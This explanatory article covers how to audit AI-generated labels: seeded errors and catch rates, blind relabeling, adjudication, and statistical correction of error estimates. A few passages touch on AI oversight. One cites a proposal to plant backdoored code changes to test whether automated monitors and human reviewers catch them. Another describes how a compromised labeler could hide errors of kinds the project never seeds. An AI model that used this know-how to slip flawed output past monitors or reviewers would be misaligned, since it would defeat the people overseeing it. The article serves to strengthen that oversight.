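None of these figures can be applied directly to label review. Writing a summary takes minutes, so a chatbot saves far more time on that than on a task that ends in a click. But chatbot use is harder to detect in label review, because the researchers in the survey mostly relied on an AI-like writing style and unusually fast answers. A click on "approve" contains no writing to examine, and a fast answer could equally come from someone who approved the label without reading it.

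*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) describes instructions that told crowd workers not to use ChatGPT and warned them that the researchers would be monitoring. Other projects disable copying and pasting or show the text as an image. Velutharambath and colleagues write that such measures can reduce the use of language models but don't eliminate it, and they suspect that a warning may give some workers the idea of using one.

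A chatbot could make an individual reviewer more accurate, since a strong model may well catch errors that a hurried person would miss. But it may also share the labeler's mistakes, as Claude Sonnet and Gemini did more than people in the study of human and AI committees. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of errors when they read the items themselves, but only 20% when they copy a chatbot that resembles the labeler. If a third of them copy the chatbot, the average catch rate falls to about 53%. If the chatbot is the same model as the labeler, approval from the reviewers who copy it may provide little independent check on the labels.

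## How can seeded errors measure what reviewers catch?

A project's records look much the same whether its reviewers read each item or paste it into a chatbot. Project managers can measure how many errors reviewers catch by adding some deliberately wrong labels to the set and counting how many of them the reviewers reject. The managers know exactly how many of these seeded errors, or seeds, there were to find.

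### Planting the errors

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose items with secure reference labels, for example ones that two people labeled separately and agreed on.
2. Replace some of the correct labels with wrong ones that the AI labeler could plausibly have given.
3. Mix these items into ordinary batches at random positions, without marking them in any way.
4. Record whether the reviewer rejects each wrong label.
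5. Take the seeds out before anyone uses the data, since a forgotten seed is a wrong label that the project created itself.

The reference labels need to be well established because a reviewer who approves a debatable seed may be right. Suppose reviewers reject 42 of 60 seeds, but six of the 18 they approved turn out to have defensible labels. Excluding those six raises the catch rate from 70% (42 of 60) to 78% (42 of 54).

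*Tampered ML* (2026) tests whether AI models can spot flaws in machine-learning experiments, and it includes a check that would also work for labels. People saw the original and altered experiments side by side and chose the sounder design. They then learned what the planted flaw was and judged it valid, ambiguous or invalid.

If reviewers also see a rationale, the one shown with a seeded error has to support the wrong label. Suppose the labeler correctly marked the wasp nest answer "unsafe", and the project changes the label to "safe" but leaves a rationale that warns about petrol. Reviewers could catch that seed without reading the answer, because the rationale contradicts the label. The project could instead have the labeler generate a rationale for the wrong label.

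### From 42 catches to a catch rate

If all 60 seeds are sound and reviewers reject 42, their catch rate is 70%. With only 60 seeds, chance could easily have moved that figure by several points. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught (0.7), n is the number of seeds (60) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is 0.688 ± 0.113, or about 57–80%.

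The formula treats every seed as an independent test. If one careless reviewer got half of the seeds, or 20 seeds repeat the same mistake, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula suggests.

The interval also applies only to the team as a whole. If six reviewers were each given ten seeded errors, the interval for a reviewer who caught seven would be about 40–89%, which is too wide to justify a bonus or a dismissal.

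### Correcting the audit

Suppose the same reviewers check 2,000 real labels drawn at random and reject 90 of them. Someone else adjudicates the 90 rejections and confirms that 56 of the labels were wrong. The confirmed error rate is 56 ÷ 2,000, or 2.8%. It contains no needless rejections, unlike the raw rejection rate, but it still leaves out the errors that reviewers approved. Dividing by the catch rate puts them back:

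estimated error rate = confirmed error rate ÷ catch rate = 2.8% ÷ 0.70 = 4.0%

The sample therefore probably contained about 80 wrong labels, of which the reviewers approved 24.

Dividing by each end of the catch rate's interval gives a range for the error rate:

| Seeds | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48–85% | 3.3–5.8% |
| 60 | 42 | 57–80% | 3.5–4.9% |
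| 240 | 168 | 64–75% | 3.7–4.4% |

These ranges leave out a second source of random variation, the sampling of the 2,000 labels. Including it widens the range for 60 seeds to roughly 2.9–5.4%. With 240 seeds, the range would still be about 3.0–5.2%, so at that point auditing more real labels would help the project more than planting more errors.

A project that can't afford to adjudicate the rejections can estimate the overcorrection rate instead, by also planting labels that it knows are correct:

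estimated error rate = (rejection rate − overcorrection rate) ÷ (catch rate − overcorrection rate)

In the example, the rejection rate is 4.5%. If reviewers reject 1.8% of the known correct labels, the estimated error rate is again about 4.0%. But if they happened to reject 3% of them, the estimate would drop to 2.2%. When errors are rare, most labels are correct, so a small mistake in this overcorrection rate changes the estimate a lot. Adjudicating 90 rejections is probably less work than planting enough correct labels to measure the overcorrection rate precisely.

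Researchers who test AI reviewers of scientific papers also measure missed errors and false alarms separately. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes planting 90 errors in 15 papers to see how many an AI checker would find. People also checked everything it flagged in a sample of 60 published papers to learn how often it raised false alarms.

### Test questions and fictitious weapons

Crowdsourcing projects have long included "gold questions", items with known answers, to measure each worker's accuracy. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, so someone who labels 400 items would get 20.

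Ordinary gold questions are a poor test of reviewers who can see the machine's labels. If the machine's labels on these questions are 95% correct, like its other labels, only one question in 20 tests whether the reviewer can catch an error. To measure the catch rate, most of the test items need wrong labels.

Airports have a closer equivalent called threat image projection, which inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots the weapon learns immediately that it was fictitious. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many airports act on the results. Under EU rules, screeners who detect too few of these images have to take remedial training and pass a test before they resume work. Donnelly and colleagues mention a field study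 in which 4% of images contained a fictitious threat, so these threats were rare but still far more common than real ones.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI companies could test the people who oversee their AI agents in the same way. They propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and reporting the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Companies have already let outsiders test some of their monitors this way. Pistillo and colleagues know of no comparable published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. In a similar test, US regulators require clinical laboratories to process samples whose known results are withheld from them.

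Where a project plants its errors determines what the test measures. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50. Hardly any errors planted at the start of this process would reach a person, so the test would reveal little about the reviewers.

Some labeling projects send reviewers only the labels the model is unsure of. If this filter forwards 20% of the wrong labels and reviewers catch 70% of those, the project catches 14% of its errors. Such a project needs seeds placed before the filter to measure the 14% and seeds placed directly in the reviewers' queue to measure the 70%.

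Dietz and colleagues similarly suggest inserting randomly flipped or adversarial labels to test whether people who check a language model's relevance labels stay vigilant. They would also reward annotators who find errors. If annotators fail to flag the planted labels, this shows that they have stopped checking critically. The idea comes from security work, and Dietz and colleagues have not tested it on labels.

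Flipping labels at random would probably make the test too easy. On a relevance scale from 0 to 3, a change from 3 to 0 is much easier to notice than a change from 3 to 2. The experts in *EduPanel* caught large scoring errors almost twice as often as small ones. Adversarial labels, chosen to be hard to spot, would be a better guide to the errors reviewers miss.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) cites a 2011 study in which rewards for correct answers to gold questions made workers more accurate. If reviewers are rewarded for catching seeded errors, their scores must also drop when they reject correct labels. Otherwise, they would earn the most by rejecting everything.

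### Do seeds make reviewers better?

If people miss rare errors partly because they don't expect them, planting more errors might improve their checking as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with students searching for letters on a screen.

In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls. A T was present in 10% of the 250 ordinary displays, and students got no feedback on these. In one condition, the researchers added 50 displays and showed the correct answer after each. Half the students saw the added displays scattered throughout the session, and every one contained a T. The other students saw them in one block, and 25 of the 50 contained a T. Both arrangements helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed very rare.

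The benefit can be narrow. In the second experiment, 160 students looked for a T or an O, each present in 10% of the ordinary displays. When all the added displays contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. When 20% of the added displays contained the other letter, students found slightly more of that letter too.

Eye tracking in a third experiment suggests that the added displays helped more by changing where students looked than by making them look longer. They looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the added displays. They found 75.6% of the targets with the added displays and 68.0% without them, but they didn't look at significantly more shapes before giving up.

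In the last experiment, some students got no feedback on the added displays and so couldn't tell them from ordinary ones. They still improved on the more frequent letter, but not on the less frequent one. Becker and colleagues conclude that people mainly respond to how common a target seems. But they recommend feedback, because an overlooked target can't make targets seem more common.

A labeling project that gives reviewers feedback on seeded errors will need a steady supply of new ones, because a reviewer who learns that an item was seeded will recognize it next time and may describe it to colleagues.

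*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an experiment that compared two ways of using the same amount of time. Under one protocol, two people searched every image independently and a third settled their disagreements. Under the other, one person searched each image and used the time saved to search extra images, which all contained a planted target and came with feedback. The extra images raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Participants knew why the extra images were there, because the researchers assumed that a hospital could not deceive its radiologists.

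When people searched for simulated tumors that were hard to tell from the background, they found more under the second protocol, but their false alarms almost tripled, to around 20%. They were no better at telling tumors from other shapes. An easier version of the task, with letters instead of tumors, gave weak evidence of a real improvement. Both versions were small, with 14 people doing the initial searches.

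These results don't contradict Becker and colleagues, who compared planted targets with no intervention. The tasks also differed. Students in the letter searches sometimes looked straight at a target and missed it, but they almost never mistook another shape for one, even when targets seemed more common. The simulated tumors were much easier to confuse with the background.

Errors in labels can be hard to notice or hard to judge. A reviewer who reads a line about lighting petrol is unlikely to doubt that it is dangerous, so seeded errors might help by getting more reviewers to read that far. If the question is whether some medical advice is cautious enough, seeded errors may only make reviewers stricter.

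Most projects would also plant far fewer errors than these researchers did. The added displays made up 17–25% of what the students saw, and the extra images in the breast-screening protocol made up over 40% of the total. A project can measure its reviewers' catch rate with a few dozen planted errors among thousands of labels, but there is little reason to expect so few to raise that rate.

Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports using threat image projection detected more threats than airports without it. Screeners also found their work more engaging when they used it. However, the airports may have differed in other ways, and US performance data are classified.

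### Seeds that are too easy

The accuracy of the corrected error rate depends on how closely the seeded errors resemble the real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first errors were so basic that the models caught them immediately. To make harder ones, the team had to delete text as well as insert mistakes, so that a reviewer would need to notice what was missing. The wasp nest rationale is hard to check for the same reason, because it leaves out the petrol.

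Most of the labeler's known mistakes are ones that reviewers caught, so seeded errors copied from them will be easier to catch than the mistakes reviewers missed. Mistakes found another way, such as through a user's complaint, are better to copy.

Seeding only errors that are easy to catch makes the project's data look better than they are. In the emissions experiment, participants caught 82% of typing errors and 31% of figures that broke the task's rules. Suppose a project seeds only typing errors, but its labeler mostly breaks rules. If the audit confirms an error rate of 3.1%, the project will use the 82% catch rate to correct it to 3.8%, although the true rate is about 10%.

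A partial remedy is to calculate a separate catch rate for each kind of error. Suppose the 60 seeds consisted of 48 simple slips and 12 misapplied rules, and the 56 errors confirmed in the audit were of the same two kinds:

| | Seeds caught | Errors confirmed in the audit | Estimated errors in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple slips | 38 of 48 (79%) | 40 | 51 |
| Misapplied rules | 4 of 12 (33%) | 16 | 48 |

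The total is about 99 wrong labels, or 4.9%, compared with 4.0% using the overall catch rate. But a catch rate based on four catches out of 12 has an interval of about 14–61%, so the number of misapplied rules could be from 26 to well over 100. If one kind of error matters most to a project, reviewers should be tested with more seeded errors of that kind, even if it is uncommon.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes grading planted errors as subtle, clear or blatant, which would let a project report a catch rate for each level. The researchers caution that their mix of errors may not match the natural mistakes in papers.

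### Seeds that reviewers recognize

Reviewers who can tell which items are tests may check those more carefully than the rest. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate how realistic the fictitious weapons looked in 600 images from their own airport. After adjusting for the mix of images they had chosen, the researchers estimated that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene. In some images the weapon seemed to pass through another object, and in others it lay where no attacker would hide it. These problems affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag.

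Screeners at that airport detected 88% of the fictitious weapons. Even if they caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the realistic ones, so recognizing flaws alone would not have raised the rate by much. They may also have noticed fewer flaws at work than in the study, where researchers had taught them what to look for. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the system still serves its purpose but are concerned that screeners may look for flaws instead of weapons.

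Labels can have similar giveaways, such as a rationale in a different style or an item about last year's news. Repetition can also expose gold questions, because a project with few of them has to reuse them and workers can compare notes. Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a browser plug-in that let a group of workers pool information and identify the gold questions. Randomizing the questions or generating them by program did not defeat the plug-in.

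Checco and colleagues found that workers with the plug-in spent longer on the gold questions it identified but did not neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work improved. However, the extra care on gold questions makes accuracy on them a poor guide to accuracy on the other questions.

Even seeds that look ordinary may overstate the catch rate. Pistillo and colleagues note that people behave differently when they suspect a test. This is a reason to plant a few seeds all the time instead of holding an occasional test week.

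### Seeds that change the error rate

Adding wrong labels, or seeds, to a batch makes errors more common, which can itself raise the catch rate. In a batch of 1,000 labels with 10 errors, adding 60 seeds raises the share of wrong labels from 1% to 6.6%. Reviewers who catch 70% of the seeds in that batch might catch a smaller share of the errors in a batch without seeds.

A project can avoid this problem by keeping the same share of seeds in every batch, so that reviewers check real errors under the conditions in which the project measured their performance. Checking the seeds takes reviewing time, however. Spreading them thinly reduces that time but makes the measurement slower. At one seed per 200 real labels, reviewers must check 12,000 real labels to see 60 seeds. That may take a small team weeks, and the labeler or the reviewers may change in the meantime.

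### Errors nobody thought to seed

A catch rate applies only to the kinds of error the project planted. The letter searches suggest that practice on one kind may not carry over to another, though the categories can sometimes be broader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an earlier experiment in which people found a rare tool more often when another tool was common, but did not find guns more often when water bottles were common.

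Suppose the audit sample of 2,000 labels contains the 80 errors from the first calculation and another 100 of a kind that reviewers never notice, such as dangerous advice phrased in slang they don't know. The audit still confirms 56 errors and the reviewers still catch 42 of 60 seeds, so the project still estimates an error rate of 4%, although the true rate is 9%.

A compromised labeler could produce this pattern if whoever corrupted it knew or guessed which errors the project seeds. Planting more errors from the same list would not reveal the problem. The project needs labels from people who have not seen the labeler's answers and who know enough to recognize errors the regular reviewers miss.

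## Does labeling blind restore an independent judgment?

In blind relabeling, a person labels the item without seeing the machine's label or reasoning, so neither can anchor their answer. For the wasp nest exchange, the reviewer would see the question, the chatbot's answer and the safety guidelines, with buttons for "safe" and "unsafe" instead of "approve" and "reject".

The project also has to hide the machine's confidence score and the reason the item reached the reviewer. If reviewers see only answers that the AI labeler marked "unsafe", they will soon notice that every item looks suspicious. If they see only items with low confidence scores, they will expect borderline cases. Mixing in randomly drawn items makes it harder to guess why any one item is there.

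Leaving information out of the reviewer's file is safer than asking reviewers to ignore it. For *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people judged a language model's answers from two experimental conditions. One, an outsider, used a form that omitted the condition's name and an automatic filter's result, so the blinding did not depend on following an instruction. Even then, a reviewer who pastes the item into a chatbot is no longer judging it independently.

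### Settling the disagreements

Once the reviewer has finished, a program compares the two sets of labels and sends the disagreements to an adjudicator. If the adjudicator knows which label came from the machine, anchoring can return. To avoid this, the project can show the labels as A and B in random order and leave out the rationales, whose style could reveal their source. Or it can hide both labels and have the adjudicator label the item from scratch.

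In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared AI judges on public benchmarks. One team member, who saw neither the benchmarks' labels nor the judges' answers, rechecked 163 items that at least one of two judges had got wrong according to the labels. On a benchmark that tests whether evidence supports an answer, both judges had disagreed with the label on 26 of these items. The team member found the label unsupported in 24 of them. Someone who had seen the labels first might have deferred to them.

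Only 20 of the 183 items the adjudicator checked were controls, so anyone who knew how the team had chosen the items could assume that almost all of them were disputed. Adding more controls would make the disputed items harder to guess, and controls on which both labels agree can reveal errors that the comparison missed. A project also needs a rule for cases that the adjudicator can't settle. On the hardest benchmark, the adjudicator couldn't settle 11 of the 69 disagreements between the two judges.

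*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) describes an adjudication process in which two people first judged each disputed case separately. They then discussed the cases on which they differed while looking at the original label and two models' predictions, so their judgments on those cases were no longer independent. If they still disagreed, the majority of all five labels decided. When there are only two possible labels, the two people's votes cancel out, so the models' prediction decides the case if both models agree.

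### Answering first, then seeing the label

Answer-first review begins the same way, but the reviewer then sees the machine's label and may revise. Only the first answer is certain to be independent, so if a project stores just the final one, no one can tell how much the machine influenced it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first: they answered before seeing the advice, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to get it. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them:

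| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Designs that made people think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (out of 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "The system was complex" (out of 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

On questions the AI got wrong, immediate advice made participants less accurate, and making them think first recovered a little under half of that loss. Participants without the AI did best on those questions but worst overall.

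Participants found the think-first designs more complex than immediate advice. Across the experiment, participants who trusted and liked a system more also tended to catch fewer of its errors. But the average differences in trust and preference between think-first and immediate advice were small and not significant. Participants more clearly disliked working without the AI, which they also found the most demanding. Blind relabeling resembles that condition, so a project that follows its reviewers' preferences would probably not use it.

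Radiologists who gave their own answers before seeing an AI's assessment hardly changed them afterwards in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022). In the experiment, 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, while the other eight saw it only after answering and could then revise.

Radiologists who saw the AI's assessment first marked as present 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65%, after any revisions, for those who answered first. The answer-first group revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgments, and 47 of those revisions added a finding that the AI had flagged. By a rough calculation, their first answers included about 61% of the flagged findings, so seeing the flags afterwards added about four percentage points. With so few radiologists, none of these differences is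 very certain.

This stubbornness had a downside, because the AI was right on 94% of findings and the radiologists on about 90%. Fogliato and colleagues reported that, on the findings with the most reliable reference labels, the answer-first group was right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62% for the other group) and less often when the AI was right (94% against 96%). The answer-first group also rated the AI as less useful. They did not take longer (a median of 139 seconds per image against 152), though individual speeds varied widely.

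A labeling project can keep both the blind answer and the revised one, using the first to measure the labeler and the second in its dataset if it proves more accurate. Even the blind answers may become less independent over time, because a reviewer who sees the machine's label after every item learns which labels it tends to give and may start to anticipate them. Revealing the machine's labels only after the whole batch would reduce this risk.

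### Second readers in breast screening

Breast screening offers much larger comparisons of blind and non-blind second opinions, because many European programs have two people read every mammogram. Both readers are human, so the evidence is about anchoring in general, not trust in machines. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analyzed records of 1,119,191 women at 43 centers in England. For about a third of the women, the screening software hid the first reader's opinion behind the word "Entered".

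Among women attending their first screening, when the first reader recommended a recall for further tests, second readers agreed an estimated 74.7% of the time if they could see that opinion and 69.8% if they were blinded to it. When the first reader did not recommend a recall, second readers recalled about 2.3% of women whether or not they were blinded. Seeing the first opinion therefore seems to have made second readers more likely to agree with a recall, but not more likely to overlook cancers.

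At these centers, arbitrators settled the disagreements. Of the women recalled after arbitration, 22.1% had cancer where the second reader was blinded and 20.6% where they were not. The share of screened women found to have cancer did not differ significantly. Blinding may not explain the whole improvement. First readers had no earlier opinion to follow, but they also recalled slightly fewer women where the second reader was blinded. The centers that used blinding may have had more experienced readers.

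The benefit of blinding depends partly on how a program handles disagreements. Cooper and colleagues describe a Dutch program that recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed. Blinded double reading there detected 83.1% of cancers, compared with 75.5% for non-blinded reading, but blinding also produced more false alarms.

An independent second reader can find much that the first one missed. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports on 99,013 mammograms in which the first reader's recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses. Blinded second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not.

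Making blinding optional may weaken it. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examines a Scottish service where second readers started blind but could choose to look at the first reader's opinion. Across 83,265 cases, second readers agreed more with first readers who were more experienced than themselves, which suggests that some of them looked, though the records did not show who. A labeling tool with a "show AI label" button should at least log when reviewers press it.

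### Blind labels in annotation projects

Duolingo used a similar arrangement for *WhoSaidIt*, its project on what short texts reveal about their speakers. One annotator per language labeled the texts without seeing the model's predictions. A senior expert then reviewed selected disagreements between the annotator and the model and audited a random sample of other items. If a case remained unclear, the annotator's label stood.

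That rule prevents the model's label from being accepted by default, but applying it requires knowing which label is the annotator's. The adjudication was therefore not fully blind, and it favored the annotator. The project also chose about two texts where the model disagreed with the older labels for every one where it agreed. Because some texts were undisputed, annotators could not assume that every old label was wrong.

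*WhoSaidIt* had no group that saw the model's labels from the start, so it can't show how much anchoring blind labeling prevented. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutoring decisions made by people who saw an AI's suggestions with those made by people who saw none. On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw no suggestions were wrong significantly less often.

### What the disagreements cost

Suppose an AI labeler is wrong on 5% of items with two possible labels, a blind reviewer is wrong on 10%, and their mistakes are independent. For 10,000 items, the results would be:

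| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 8,550 (they agree) | 950 (they disagree) |
| Machine wrong | 450 (they disagree) | 50 (they agree) |

The blind labels expose 450 of the machine's 500 errors, or 90%. But the reviewer and the machine disagree on 1,400 items, or 14% of the total, and the machine is wrong on fewer than a third of those. On the remaining 50 machine errors, or 0.5% of all items, the reviewer makes the same mistake, so nothing flags them.

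A team that treated every disagreement as a machine error would report an error rate of 14%, nearly three times the true rate. If it replaced the machine's labels with the reviewer's, it would double the number of errors in its dataset. Disagreements in blind relabeling therefore need adjudication, which a quick approve-or-reject check may not seem to require.

An adjudicator who always sided with the machine would be right on 68% of the disagreements but would correct none of the machine's errors, which is another reason to hide which label came from the machine. Adjudication improves the dataset only if the adjudicator is right on more than 68% of disagreements. At 90%, the error rate falls from 5% to 1.9%, but at 75% it falls only to 4%. Disputed items are probably harder than average, so adjudicators' actual accuracy may be closer to 75%.

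Relabeling all 10,000 items at 30 seconds each would take about 83 hours, and adjudicating 1,400 disagreements at two minutes each would take another 47. A sample is enough if the goal is only to estimate the error rate. Relabeling 2,000 items would produce about 280 disagreements, and accurate adjudication would confirm about 90 machine errors, or 4.5% of the sample, which is close to the true 5%.

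As the labeler improves, a smaller share of the disagreements sent to adjudication are machine errors. If the machine errs on only 1% of items, the same reviewer disagrees with it on 1,080 of 10,000 items, and only 90 of those are machine errors. A more careful reviewer who errs on 3% disagrees with it on 394, of which 97 are machine errors. Paying more for accurate reviewers can therefore save money on adjudication.

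### Mistakes that survive blinding

A reviewer who labels blind may still follow the same bad guidelines as the machine. For *WhoSaidIt*, language experts refined the guidelines with help from GPT-4o, and the team then used these guidelines to write the models' prompts. One rule treats "I seldom go fishing" as a sign that the speaker eats meat. A blind annotator and a model that both apply this rule will agree, but their agreement is no evidence that the rule makes sense.

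Guidelines can greatly affect what counts as an error. After *WhoSaidIt* refined its guidelines, the new labels for whether the speaker of an English text was male agreed with the old ones barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.03). *WhoSaidIt* deliberately included many disputed texts, which lowers this figure. For Japanese texts, where annotators inferred gender differently, the kappa was 0.91.

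If guidelines are vague, blind reviewers may disagree for reasons unrelated to the machine. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes two annotators, a non-expert and a professional team, who labeled 90 items without seeing the models' labels. They had to decide whether research had "substantially resolved" a question, but the guidelines didn't specify how skeptical to be. Agreement between the annotators had a kappa of 0.17, compared with 0.60 between two leading models. The models' higher agreement doesn't show that their labels are correct, since they may share an unintended reading of the phrase.

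A project can measure how much people disagree by having two of them label some of the same items blind. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a second expert labeled 100 responses without seeing either the first expert's labels or the AI judge's. Kappa was 0.54 between the two experts and 0.52 between the judge and the first expert. When the figures are this close, a disagreement between the judge and one expert is weak evidence of which of them is wrong.

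Some items are too hard for the reviewers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that people adopted a model's wrong suggestion 61% of the time on a set of items where the model had low confidence. When they rejected it, they were right only 28.9% of the time. Hiding the suggestion would have prevented people from copying it, but most would probably have given another wrong answer.

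People and models also make some of the same mistakes even when neither sees the other's answers, as Shi and colleagues found with their unassisted committees. Suppose the blind reviewer makes half of the machine's 500 errors in the example above, while the reviewer's overall error rate stays at 10%. The check then misses 250 machine errors instead of 50, even though the number of disagreements falls from 1,400 to 1,000, which could look like an improvement.

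### Is an independent test set worth the effort?

Dietz, who with colleagues named the "Rubber-Stamp Effect", also has doubts about blind labeling. In *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, Dietz accepts that grading items before seeing any machine score removes anchoring, but objects that it is slow and tedious, and that people must reduce a long answer and a complicated set of criteria to a single number without support. Two people may read the criteria differently or overlook different passages, and boredom can make them stop trying.

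People can also refine their criteria as they grade. Dietz cites 2024 research on this "criteria drift", which occurs because some criteria become clear only after people have seen actual outputs. The first 50 grades in a test set may then follow a different standard from the last 50. Regrading some early items at the end would reveal this, but it would add tedious work.

These objections are strongest for scores on long answers. Deciding whether an answer contains dangerous instructions is a narrower task, and a reviewer with clear guidelines can do it without help from a model. Drift and boredom also affect reviewers who can see the machine's label, but may be harder to notice in them because the label keeps their answers consistent.

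Dietz would rather have experts decide what information a good answer must contain, then have a model search large numbers of answers for it. This makes better use of experts' time and still lets people set the standard. For the wasp nest question, an expert could specify that a safe answer never recommends lighting fuel. The model could still miss that advice when a chatbot words it differently, so someone would have to check a sample of the answers, preferably without seeing what the model had decided.

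## What can be done when most labels cannot be relabeled blind?

A project with 50,000 labels may be able to afford blind relabeling for only a few hundred of them. Suppose it draws 300 at random, has people label them blind and adjudicates the disagreements. If the AI labeler's true error rate is 5%, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5 percentage points, so the estimate will usually fall between 2.5% and 7.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. A project that also has thousands of label-visible checks can use them to narrow the range.

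### Checking many labels and relabeling a few

In two-phase sampling, reviewers first check a large number of labels in the ordinary way, with the label visible. The project then draws a random subset of the same items, including ones that reviewers approved, and has different people relabel them blind. The subset shows how often the first check was wrong:

error rate = (share rejected × share of rejected labels that are wrong) + (share approved × share of approved labels that are wrong)

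The shares rejected and approved come from the large check, and the shares that are wrong come from the blind subset.

Suppose reviewers check 10,000 labels and reject 450, or 4.5%. After adjudication, the blind subset of 300 looks like this:

| | Machine label correct | Machine label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approved | 282 | 6 | 288 |
| Reviewer rejected | 3 | 9 | 12 |

The estimated error rate is 0.045 × 9/12 + 0.955 × 6/288, or about 5.4%. About 200 of the 9,550 approved labels are probably wrong, though the number could be anywhere from about 90 to 430. Reviewers caught 9 of the 15 errors in the subset, a catch rate of 60%. These are the labeler's real errors, so nobody has to guess which kinds to seed. With only 15 errors, though, the interval for the catch rate runs from 36% to 80%.

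The margin of error is now about 1.9 points instead of 2.5. The project could get the same precision from about 500 blind items without a label-visible check. At 30 seconds per item and two minutes per disagreement, the extra 200 blind items would take less than three hours, while checking 10,000 labels takes 83 hours. The label-visible check is therefore a poor way to measure the error rate, but it makes sense if the project needs it anyway to remove errors. Here it would remove about 340.

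Statisticians have long corrected cheap measurements with a few accurate ones. *Adjusting for Misclassification* (2013) traces the problem to Bross, who showed in 1954 that ordinary methods can be seriously biased when some items are in the wrong category. It traces the remedy, double sampling, to Tenenbein in 1970. Tenenbein chose the two sample sizes by weighing cost against precision, according to *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026).

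### Why the blind subset has to be random

If a team uses its blind labels only on the items most likely to be wrong, it learns nothing about errors in the rest. Suppose a model labels 10,000 items, with low confidence in 1,000 labels, of which 200 are wrong, and high confidence in the other 9,000, of which 300 are wrong. Relabeling 300 low-confidence items would find about 60 errors but give no information about the 300 errors among the high-confidence labels. A sample drawn only from disagreements with a second model has the same problem, because it leaves out any error that both models make.

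A model's confidence can also be useless for finding its errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, GPT-5-mini judged whether AI assistants in 306 transcripts were behaving suspiciously. The researchers tried 39 ways of computing the model's confidence, and all were close to chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. On one of the three sets of transcripts, the model was wrong about 40% of the time but still highly confident.

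A random sample can give some items a higher chance of selection than others. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) describes how to choose strategically which items to label and still get valid confidence intervals. The project has to give every item a nonzero chance of selection, know what that chance is, and weight the results accordingly.

In the example, a team could draw 150 items from each confidence group. If it found 30 errors among the low-confidence items and five among the high-confidence ones, the raw error rate would be 11.7%. Weighting each group by its size gives 0.1 × 30/150 + 0.9 × 5/150, or 5%. The margin of error would be about 2.7 points, slightly worse than with uniform sampling, because most of the uncertainty comes from the larger group. Drawing 60 low-confidence and 240 high-confidence items would reduce the margin to about 2.3 points.

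### Adding machine labels to the estimate

Sometimes a project wants to know something about the data, such as what share of a chatbot's answers are unsafe. Prediction-powered inference estimates this from many machine labels and a few human ones:

estimate = average machine label on all items + average of (human label − machine label) on the random subset

Suppose an AI labeler marks 8% of 50,000 answers unsafe. People label 300 of those answers without seeing the AI's labels and find 12 unsafe answers that it marked safe and 3 safe answers that it marked unsafe. The correction is (12 − 3) ÷ 300, or 3 percentage points, which raises the estimated share of unsafe answers from 8% to 11%.

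*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of this estimate, which in simpler notation is

p(1 − p)/N + (d − b²)/n

where p is the machine's 8%, N is 50,000, d is the share of the subset on which people and the machine disagree (5%), b is the correction (3%) and n is 300. The margin of error is about 2.5 points, compared with 3.5 for the 300 human labels alone.

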